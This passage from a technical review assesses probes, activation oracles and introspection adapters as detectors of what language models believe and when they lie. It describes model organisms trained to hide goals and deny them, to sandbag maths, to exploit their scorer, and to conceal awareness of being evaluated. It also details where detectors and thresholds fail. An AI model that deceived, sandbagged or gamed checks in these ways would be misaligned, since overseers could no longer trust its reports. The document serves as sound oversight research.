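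This solution causes a problem when the decoder also reads the chain of thought. The chain-of-thought judge did best in the tests by Cooney and colleagues, partly because they had selected lies that were visible in the chain of thought. Smith and colleagues describe a related problem. If experimenters rely on the chain of thought for their labels, they will label every lie the model doesn't mention there as honest. They then won't be able to tell whether a detector catches lies in general or only those the model has written about.

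SDF offers another way to establish what the model believes, because experimenters can confirm the belief before they train the model's behavior, as long as they check it again afterwards. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect more than what the model says. A model that has learned to deny that Tarvold valves are safe might still treat them as safe when it plans a maintenance schedule. The tasks used to confirm the belief have to differ from the decision that the alignment check will score. Otherwise the experimenters would infer the belief from an action and then use that belief to judge the same action.

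Before running the decoder, experimenters should also decide which organisms hold their implanted beliefs. Otherwise they could explain away every miss by deciding afterwards that the belief was absent, and no result would count against the decoder. Hollinsworth and colleagues investigated the Maths Sandbagger after their probe did badly on it, and argued that the probe was probably working as expected. They may be right, and they had other evidence, including results from activation oracles. But activation oracles also read activations, so they aren't fully independent of a probe.

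### A checklist for accepting an organism

The checks below use the valve example. Experimenters should set the pass marks in advance and repeat the checks after any further training.

| Check | Accept if | Reject if |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Before the conduct training, the P, neutral and not-P models choose differently where the payoffs say they should | The three models choose alike |
| Indirect use | On unused tasks that never ask about safety, the P model relies on the valves being safe much more often than the neutral model | The difference appears only in answers to direct questions |
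| Challenge | The model keeps the belief when a user objects without giving evidence | The model drops the belief after a bare objection |
| Response to evidence | A loyal model leaves a valve shut after reading that its seal is cracked | The model opens every Tarvold valve whatever the evidence |
| Role-play | The belief remains after the user tells the model to stop role-playing | The model says it was only playing along |
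| Setting | The belief appears on both the day and night shifts, close to the situation that the check will score | The belief appears on only one shift |
| Independence | At least one strong piece of evidence comes from a channel that the decoder can't read | All the evidence comes from what the decoder reads |

Experimenters can keep an organism that passes these checks even if a strict probe can still distinguish the implanted fact from ordinary knowledge. They should then include implanted true facts in the decoder test to find out whether the decoder detects belief or synthetic training. They should also report how many organisms and individual responses they rejected and why, since discarding most candidates may leave only the easy ones.

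## Testing whether a decoder recovers the implanted belief

Once the models have passed the checks for belief, experimenters can use a decoder to estimate the probability each model assigns to Tarvold valves being safe. A high estimate for the P model proves little by itself, because a decoder could produce it without reading the belief. Comparing the estimates across the matched set of models rules out most other explanations.

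### The readings to expect

The table shows what four decoders would output for the sentence "Tarvold valves are safe to open during a pressure alarm". The first row uses the illustrative beliefs from earlier, and the other rows show the pattern to look for rather than exact values.

| What the decoder tracks | P model | Neutral model | Not-P model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's belief | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
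| Truth in the world | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Finetuning on valve safety | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| How familiar the sentence is | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A decoder that tracks truth gives the same reading for all three models, because the facts don't depend on which documents a model was trained on. A decoder that tracks finetuning on valve safety gives a high reading for both the P and the not-P model. A decoder that reacts to any training about Tarvold gives a high reading for all three, and experimenters will need the unmodified model to detect this.

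Familiarity is harder to rule out, because it produces the same pattern as belief. The P model was trained on thousands of claims that the valves are safe, and the not-P model on thousands of claims that they are not. Experimenters could quote and reject the safety claim in the not-P documents about as often as they assert it in the P documents. They could also test the decoder on consequences that no document mentions, such as whether a technician would need protective clothing to open a valve.

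### Truth probes

Experimenters train a truth probe on simple statements that are clearly true or clearly false. They run the model on each statement, record its activations at one layer and look for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest kind, a mass-mean probe, uses the difference between the average activations:

w = average for true statements − average for false statements

The probe scores a new statement by the position of the statement's activation along w, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1.

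This example uses activations of two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. Suppose true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 2), so w is (2, −1) and the midpoint is (2, 1.5). If the Tarvold sentence produces (2.5, 1) in the P model, subtracting the midpoint gives (0.5, −0.5). The score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5, which gives a reading of 0.82. If the sentence produces (1.5, 2) in the not-P model, the score is −1.5 and the reading is 0.18.

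The method doesn't fix the scale of these readings. Doubling w would change them to 0.95 and 0.05 without changing which statements score higher. A reading of 0.82 therefore doesn't mean the model is 82% sure.

Models believe most of the simple truths in a truth probe's training set, so the probe could learn to track either truth or belief. Testing it on a false implanted belief can show which one it tracks. In the belief-depth tests, truth probes usually classified plausible claims implanted with SDF as true. The evidence is less clear for blatant falsehoods. In a small study of Llama 3 8B, training on 40,000 documents with false instructions for baking cakes raised a mass-mean probe's reading of the false claim from 0.09 to 0.47, still below one half. The study had no other measure of belief, so it is unclear whether the probe understated the model's belief or the model only partly believed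 the claim.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made activation oracles by training copies of a language model, and used them as follows:

1. Run the target model on a prompt and record its activations at one or more tokens.
2. Write a question for the oracle, such as "What is this person's favorite food?", with a placeholder token for each recorded activation.
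3. While the oracle processes the question, add each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder. The oracle continues with h + (length of h) × v/(length of v), so both parts have the same length.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

The team trained oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the recorded activations. All the activations came from the original model. The team then used the oracles, without further training, on finetuned copies of that model.

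| Planted information | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word in a Taboo model | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals |
| Encoded instruction in a Secret Side Constraint model | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that reads internals |
| Facts about invented people, open-weight models | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained oracle |
| Facts about invented people, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | about the same with less varied training |

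The test with invented people comes closest to testing an implanted belief. The team finetuned models on 500 synthetic biographies and interviews for each of 100 people, covering facts such as their favourite food and country of origin. The prompt then gave only the person's name, so the oracle couldn't get the answer from the prompt. But the finetuning may not have implanted firm beliefs. The models answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the low scores don't necessarily show a failure of the oracle.

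Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and aren't trained to express uncertainty. In one training task, the oracle also has to answer "Is this statement true?", which rewards it for reporting the truth even where the target model disagrees. Experimenters should therefore ask what the model believes, and use false implanted facts to check that this wording changes the oracle's answers.

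*Current activation oracles are hard to use* tests the released oracles for Qwen3 on new tasks. A judge model rated 49% of the answers in one set as vague or generic. The paper also describes a problem it calls text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the words near an activation and answers from those. Its answers can then appear to reveal the model's thinking when they are based only on text the model wrote.

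One of their experiments resembles a comparison between the P and not-P models. They gave the target model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They then compared its activations on the same words after each kind of problem, using 54 neutral pieces of its reasoning such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave both activations in a pair the same classification in 53 of the 54 pairs, and it never correctly identified the missing fact. Another experiment tested whether the oracle could tell when a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer. Its AUROC was 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, which probably inflated the result.

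An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. When the researchers asked about subjects censored in China, the oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them. Given only the text of the conversation, a copy of Qwen did about as well as the oracle on most prompts. However, when the researchers pushed the target model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

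The Tarvold models avoid some of these problems. An oracle trained on the original model has no information about Tarvold. If experimenters give all three models the same prompt, text inversion can't explain a difference between the oracle's readings of them. Experimenters should still run the oracle without activations, and give a text-only model the same prompt, to measure how much of the score depends on the activations.

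*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improving the method with better conversational training data and gives the oracle activations from several layers and positions at once, but expects the largest gains to come from a better self-supervised training task. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, which applies the method to models more than ten times the size of Llama 3.3 70B. Larger oracles will need the same controls, since a more capable model may also be better at reconstructing text and know more about the subject.

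Experimenters should train the oracle before they implant the belief. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*, trained one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle could detect the other model's fixation but rarely its own. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports a similar result for models with a secret word. An oracle trained from the P model might therefore miss the implanted belief.

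### Introspection adapters

An introspection adapter makes a finetuned model describe what it learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) finetuned hundreds of copies of one model to have known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks or making mistakes only when correcting spelling. They then trained a single adapter on many of these copies at once, keeping the weights that produced each behaviour fixed and adjusting the adapter until the model described that behaviour when asked. A second stage of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

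An investigating agent used the adapter and made ten guesses about each of the 56 AuditBench models. At least one of the ten guesses was right in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals.

The adapter was less good at finding the reason for a model's behaviour. One model had learned dozens of ways to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 such habits, compared with two without it, but it never reported trying to get a high score. The adapter also produced false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models trained to underperform, 33% of their responses described some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of responses from comparable models without the habit.

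An introspection adapter seems to report recent changes better than long-standing ones. When an adapter was trained on the original model and a behaviour was added later, the model described the behaviour in 22% to 26% of responses. When the behaviour was present throughout the adapter's training, the figures were 8% and 10%. The adapter may therefore respond partly to what finetuning has changed, which is one of the shortcuts the matched models are meant to expose.

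These experiments mostly concern behaviours, so their scores don't show how well an adapter would report a belief about valves. To test that, experimenters could train an adapter on models with many other implanted propositions, in both true and false versions, and keep Tarvold for the test. They would also have to remove the adapter when the model chooses whether to open the valve, because the adapter might change the model's behaviour.

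### Traces that narrow training leaves behind

Asking an SDF model about its surprising beliefs can expose the implanted fact, and the model's activations can reveal what it was trained on even when the prompt is unrelated to the fact. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms, 20 of which they made with SDF. They ran each finetuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens.

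They interpreted this average difference in two ways. They translated it into words, which included "Culinary" for a model trained on false baking facts. They also added a larger version of the difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When they asked this model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about a method for baking cakes.

An AI agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms after at most five test prompts. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For the SDF models, the agent could pass by naming the topic, such as cake baking, without naming any of the false facts. Its answers received one of the top two grades, which required more detail, for only 30% of all the organisms. A decoder could learn from a trace like this that the P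 and not-P models had both read about valve safety, but it might not learn which conclusion the documents supported.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. The synthetic documents all concern the same subject, so the model can predict them better by always keeping that subject partly active. To test this, they replaced the finetuned models' activations along the trace's direction with those of the original model. The finetuned models then predicted the synthetic documents less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary web text better.

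Mixing web text into the training data weakened the trace. One web document for every ten synthetic ones reduced it substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agents no longer reliably identified even the topic. But on Llama 3.2 1B, the mixture also weakened the implanted facts, so experimenters who use it have to confirm again that the model holds the belief.

More recently, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found similar signs in individual neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, comparing the neurons of finetuned models with those of the originals helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. A decoder that relies on such a comparison should at least have to distinguish P from not-P. Experimenters can make the test stricter by withholding the original model from the decoder, since they would have no such model for a belief that formed during ordinary training.

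### Changes to neighbouring beliefs

The best action often depends on more than one belief. Suppose waiting has a value to the operator of −20 if the pressure alarm is real and 0 if it is false, and the model assigns probability q to the alarm being real. Opening the valve is still worth 50p − 40, where p is the model's probability that the valve is safe, and waiting is now worth −20q. The model should therefore open the valve if p is above 0.8 − 0.4q. If p is 0.70, it should open the valve when q is 0.5 and wait when q is 0.1. If documents about reliable valves also make the model doubt the alarm, a decoder that reads only p can lead to the wrong verdict.

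The small Llama 3 study tested whether implanted facts spread in this way. For each of three blatantly false facts, the researcher had a language model write 20 statements that the fact would make more likely and 20 that denied those statements, then checked them all by hand. One fact was the discovery of a new dwarf planet, which would make it more likely that schools had updated their science curricula. The table shows the average probe readings before and after SDF.

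| Model and false fact | The fact itself | Statements it supports | Their denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cake baking | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| 3B, sums that depend on location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| 8B, cake baking | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| 8B, dwarf planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
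| 8B, sums that depend on location | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The belief spread to supporting statements in all three 3B models but clearly in only one of the 8B models. The 3B models were also less selective, since their readings changed for unrelated statements when they should not have. Implanting a belief about valves could therefore change a model's beliefs about alarms, or leave them unchanged when the documents imply they should change.

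These readings aren't coherent probabilities. The probabilities of a statement and its denial should add up to 1, but after training the average readings for the pairs in the table add up to between 0.80 and 1.25. An experimenter who used the readings directly in an expected-value calculation could get different answers depending on whether the probe was applied to a statement or its denial.

SDF also made simple truths and falsehoods harder for the probe to tell apart. In the original 8B model, the probe's average reading was 0.88 higher for true statements than for false ones. After training on the false facts, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, and retraining the probe on the finetuned model did not restore it. Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75. False content may therefore not be the only cause of the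 smaller gap, which is another reason to use neutral Tarvold documents as the control.

Experimenters should list the beliefs that affect the decision and run the decoder on each of them in all three models. If the readings for alarms and gauges differ between the P and not-P models, the experimenters can change the documents or state these facts in the prompt so that every model has the same information.

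### Beliefs that change from prompt to prompt

An implanted belief about Tarvold stays the same across conversations, so a decoder could succeed by recognizing the model. That doesn't work when the belief depends on the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from Qwen3.5-27B whose belief about whether it is under evaluation depends on the prompt.

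They first trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models, called X100, that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model learned to use the symbol, but it also reasoned at length about whether to do so. They therefore had another model remove this reasoning from its responses, and trained the original model to prefer the edited versions. The symbol then served as a label for each response, while the written reasoning mentioned evaluation much less often.

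The table shows how often the symbol appeared for four sets of prompts.

| Prompts | No added instruction | Told that it is an X100 model | Also told that this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench harmful requests | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment scenarios | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| WildChat conversations with real users | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

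Donnelly and colleagues built ten linear probes, an activation oracle and 22 measures from the Jacobian lens, all using the original model, so none of them could incorporate the symbol's meaning. When given activations recorded before the symbol appeared, none reliably predicted whether the response would contain it.

Part of the problem may be that the symbol is an imperfect label for the model's belief. Telling the model that it was under evaluation had a large effect on its use of the symbol with harmful requests, which suggests that the symbol tracks more than exam-like wording. But the same statement almost never produced the symbol in the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, where the model may have believed the statement without adding the symbol. The second stage of training also used only benchmark responses with the symbol and user conversations without it, which could have taught the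 model to link the symbol to a style of question. The decoders' failure is therefore good evidence that they can't predict the symbol, but weaker evidence that they can't read the belief.

Another kind of decoder has had more success on a different model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the team supported these findings with independent methods. These case studies show that the method can find such beliefs, but they do not measure how many it misses.

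For the valves, experimenters could place one of two inspection reports early in the prompt, one favourable and one describing a cracked seal. Both prompts would then continue with the same long passage about an unrelated part of the plant. The decoder would read activations only at the end of this passage, where the nearby words are identical. Experimenters would also need to use separate copies of the same conversation to confirm that each report had changed the model's belief.

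### Which scores to report

A decoder's results should include its ranking of beliefs, the accuracy of its probabilities and its errors near the point where the best action changes. The example below compares two decoders on five models whose beliefs the experimenters have confirmed. The payoffs are the same as in the original valve decision, so a model should open the valve if its belief is above 0.8.

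| Confirmed belief that the valve is safe | Decoder A | Decoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| **Average error** | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| **Readings on the wrong side of 0.8** | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Decoder A ranks the models perfectly, but with it the check would flag two models as misaligned that were right to open the valve. Decoder B ranks some models incorrectly, but those errors don't affect the check's decision. A would still score higher on AUROC, because AUROC measures only ranking.

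Decoder A's readings are too close to 0.5, and experimenters could correct this by stretching its scale. If they stretched the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) so that a reading of 0.75 became 0.95, A's reading of 0.70 would also move to the correct side of the threshold. But its reading of 0.65 for the model with a belief of 0.75 would become 0.84, which is on the wrong side. Experimenters should choose the correction using other propositions, so that it doesn't depend on the beliefs under test.

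A belief decoder's probability should match the model's own degree of belief, even when the model is 95% sure of something false. The decoder therefore can't be judged like a forecaster, by checking whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Experimenters have to estimate the model's degree of belief without the decoder, for example by offering the model decisions with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and finding the point at which it stops opening the valve. Weaker models often misapply payoffs, so experimenters should first check that the model switches at the right point when the prompt states the probability.

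Experimenters should also report how many answers were too vague to score, and how a text-only model did on the same questions. They should calculate the uncertainty from the number of implanted propositions, because many questions about the same valve test only one belief.

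## Testing the check on lies and false denials

Researchers have tested the whole check, from belief to verdict, mostly on lies. When the action is a statement, experimenters only have to assume that the principal wants honesty, so they can compare the statement with the belief without setting payoffs.

A lie still has a belief-action gap. Suppose the principal gives a true statement a value of 1 and a false one a value of 0. If a model believes with probability p that a Tarvold valve is safe, saying "it is safe" has an expected value of p, and saying "it is unsafe" has an expected value of 1 − p. Saying that the valve is unsafe therefore has a gap of 0.90 at a belief of 0.95, and a gap of 0.20 at a belief of 0.60. Saying "it is safe" is the better statement whenever the belief is above 0.5, so a decoder that misreads 0.95 as 0.75 still leads to the right verdict. The same error gave the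 wrong verdict on opening the valve, where the threshold was 0.8.

Hollinsworth and colleagues use the term *knowing falsehood* for a statement that a model makes while believing it false. Such a statement can be true. If a model wrongly believes that an unsafe valve is safe but tells the operator that it is unsafe, the model has lied, even though the operator now has correct information. The definition excludes silence and misleading statements that the model believes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

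Experimenters can ask a model what it believes in a neutral setting and compare the answer with what it says under pressure, as *The MASK Benchmark* does. In its tests, larger models were more accurate but no more honest by this measure. Most lie detectors classify the statement directly, without this comparison. That tests decoding and scoring together, so experimenters can't tell from a wrong verdict which one failed.

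### Earlier results

Two studies from late 2025 gave mixed results. Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, includes models told to lie and models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that two well-known kinds of detector had balanced accuracy close to chance in many Liars' Bench settings.

Cooney and colleagues also questioned some of the benchmark's labels. In one setting, models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. The benchmark labels an answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is worded harmlessly but incorrectly when the wording sounds harmful. When Cooney and colleagues had another model review the answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it disputed the answer key for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. They are unsure how much this affected the results. A wrong answer key may matter little if the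 model believed the keyed answer, since giving a different answer would still be a lie.

The other study, from Anthropic, covered 32 dishonest model organisms, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*. A summary titled *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that asking a model separately to classify its own statements detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. Finetuning for honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Probes did much worse. Cooney and colleagues note that one common type performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it's unclear from one model whether its capability or something else about it caused this.

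Asking the model whether it lied doesn't avoid the problem of establishing what it believes. Smith and colleagues argue that many of the difficulties with testing probes apply equally to follow-up questions such as "did you just lie?"

### Four detectors and 31 models

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, first on models instructed to lie and then on the 13 organisms whose beliefs they had verified.

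| Detector | What it uses | How it reaches a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | The model's reasoning and answer, without the system prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a lie |
| Apollo probe | Activations throughout the answer | A classifier trained on simple facts, with instructions to be honest or deceptive, gives each token a score, and the average decides |
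| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the model's yes-or-no reply to "did you lie?" | A classifier trained on such replies after true and false answers about which country a city is in |
| Unrelated Questions | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 unrelated questions | A classifier trained on how these probabilities differ after lies and honest answers |

For the instructed lies, the team used trivia questions that each model answered correctly when nothing encouraged it to lie. They paired each question with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and one of 64 that encourage lying, which gave about 5,000 examples. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

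They ran this test on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. One exception was the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy of only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the set.

The judge reached 0.98 or 0.99 on several models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer. Part of the trend for the judge may therefore reflect whether a model writes out its reasoning.

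In this test, the honest answers are true and the lies are false, so a detector could do well by recognizing false statements without knowing what the model believes. According to EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, a report on a lie-detection contest, one strength of judge models is that they can use their own knowledge as a stand-in for what the suspect knows. This method would fail on a model with an implanted false belief. If the model believes an unsafe valve is safe, a judge that knows the facts would label it a liar for saying the valve is safe and would miss the lie if it said the valve was unsafe.

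### The fall on trained organisms

The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
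| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes had the same AUROC on the organisms, so they ranked lies above honest denials equally often. The Apollo probe's lower balanced accuracy must come from its threshold. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of all three detectors to flag 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. Denials under questioning may score in a different range from those replies. For example, a probe that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest denials has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if most of the lies it misses score higher than most of the honest denials.

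To find out whether finetuning had caused the drop, the team gave the original Qwen 3.5 27B the Gender Secret instructions as a prompt. This made the model behave much like the organism without changing its weights. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions still had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so they had trouble with this kind of lie even without finetuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that finetuning caused its drop on the organism. Finetuning may have made the belief harder to read or produced a weaker belief than the prompt did, and the control results are consistent with both explanations.

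The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 on instructed lies by the two Qwen models they were built from. Even 0.82 overstates its accuracy, because the judge read the same reasoning that the team had used to select the lies. No organism had learned to keep signs of lying out of its reasoning, as a model evading detection might.

### An error in setting a threshold

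The Apollo probe comes from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest responses. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the published code. With the error corrected, the detection rate on a set of role-playing prompts fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The probe averages its scores over the tokens in a response, so the threshold should be one that 1% of honest responses' averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from every honest response and chose a threshold that 1% of token scores exceeded. This gives long responses more influence on the threshold because they contribute more tokens.

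Suppose there are 95 honest responses of 200 tokens each, with every token scoring 0.2, and five of 10 tokens each, with every token scoring 0.6. The short responses contribute only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, less than 1%, so the pooled threshold is 0.2. But five of the 100 responses average above 0.2, so the probe's false-positive rate is 5%, not 1%, and the threshold, which is too low, inflates its detection rate.

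AUROC would not have revealed this mistake, because it doesn't use a threshold. Experimenters can find such errors by running the finished detector on new honest responses and counting how many it flags.

### Matched denials

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested larger probes on the seven organism types from the earlier study, all built on Qwen 3.6 27B, and on their own Bird Labs model. They trained the probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of lies and honest statements. Whether a statement in these transcripts is false can be determined from the conversation or from well-known facts, so the labels don't depend on which model is being tested, unlike labels for denials of a hidden goal.

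Their most flexible design, the axial probe, is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and from every token of the last question and answer. They tested it on the organisms as follows:

1. Question each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals that only other organisms have.
2. Keep the false denials whose reasoning reveals the goal, and the true denials whose reasoning raises no suspicion.
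3. Delete the reasoning, and add the question "Did you respond truthfully?"
4. Run the probe once with "Yes." as the reply and once with "No.", and use the difference between its two scores.

The baseline was the probability the organism itself gave to admitting the lie ("No") instead of denying it ("Yes"). This self-report can reveal a lie even when the organism would still answer "Yes". For example, if the organism gives "No" a probability of 10% after every lie and 1% after every honest denial, ranking the cases by that probability puts every lie above every honest denial.

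The last two columns show the share of lies each method caught with its threshold set to flag at most 2% of that organism's honest denials.

| Organism | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs, enterprise customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Animal Welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Contextual Optimism | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
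| Hallucinates Citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Self Promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Gender Secret (male) | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Gender Secret (female) | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Maths Sandbagger | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| **Median** | **0.91** | **0.91** | **40%** | **39%** |

On five of the eight organisms, the probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. But at the 2% threshold it caught only 40% of lies on the median organism, and the 94% applies to Bird Labs alone. The self-report did about as well overall and needs no probe. The probe did better on Contextual Optimism and the self-report did better on both Gender Secret models, so combining them might catch more lies than either does alone.

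Each organism lies about one topic and gives honest denials about others, so some of the difference in scores could come from the topic. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two organisms that deny the same goal, where only one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, the probe separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 99.5%. This comparison rules out the topic as an explanation but introduces differences between the two models. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that the probe isn't responding only to the topic or only to the model, at least for Bird Labs.

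The team also tested the probes on 90 politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. All four probe designs had an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. But a judge model labelled these answers by whether they contained falsehoods, so this test has the same weakness as the trivia questions.

### Why the two studies disagree

Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs, while Hollinsworth and colleagues described their probes as highly effective on the same organisms. The disagreement is smaller than the main figures suggest, because the 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe and the 0.91 for the axial probe are different measures.

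The 0.65 is a balanced accuracy and the 0.91 is an AUROC. A probe that catches 40% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest denials has a balanced accuracy of (40% + 98%)/2, or 69%, which is close to the Did-You-Lie probe's 65%. But the Did-You-Lie probe had an advantage, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set its threshold using each organism's own honest denials. An auditor could not do that without already knowing which denials were honest.

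For a fairer comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues also calculated AUROC for both probes on the seven shared organism types. This time they applied the axial probe to the denial with the reasoning still in place and no follow-up question.

| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | Simple probe on one layer (range over four deeper layers) | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench types | 0.74 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.91 |
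| Gender Secret | 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Maths Sandbagger | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.94 |

The axial probe did much better on most organisms and slightly worse on the Maths Sandbagger. Several differences could explain its lead:

- Probe design. A simple probe on one layer, trained on the same data as the axial probe, had a median of 0.86 at its best layer. The more complex design therefore accounts for roughly half of the 0.19 gap between the medians. Its share could be larger, since the team identified the best layer from the test results themselves, which favours the simple probe.
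- Case selection. Both teams kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues also removed honest denials whose reasoning looked suspicious, and tested only the Qwen 3.6 versions. Cooney and colleagues averaged over organisms built from Qwen 3.5 as well, and took their honest answers from control questions.
- Visible reasoning. On the Gender Secret models, the axial probe scored 0.95 with the reasoning present and between 0.81 and 0.83 in the test without it. Some of its success may come from sentences in which the model states that it knows the user's gender.
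- Training data. The Did-You-Lie probe learned from lies about the locations of cities, whereas the axial probe learned from 28 families of examples.

Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't measure the separate effects of the last three differences, so it is unclear how much the training data matters. Varied training data alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on more varied lies, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

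Hopkins and colleagues had similar trouble. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings in which models lie under pressure, then finetuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. On the types of lie included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, and adding more varied training data didn't help. Detectors trained on cases where a model falsely claimed it couldn't draw with text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. This suggests that the detectors learned features of particular kinds of lie rather than features that all the lies share.

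Their labels may be partly responsible, since about 25% of them changed when a judge with fuller information reviewed the examples. Larger models did well without finetuning, and Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Models did better when asked whether *the AI in this conversation* had lied than when asked whether they themselves had.

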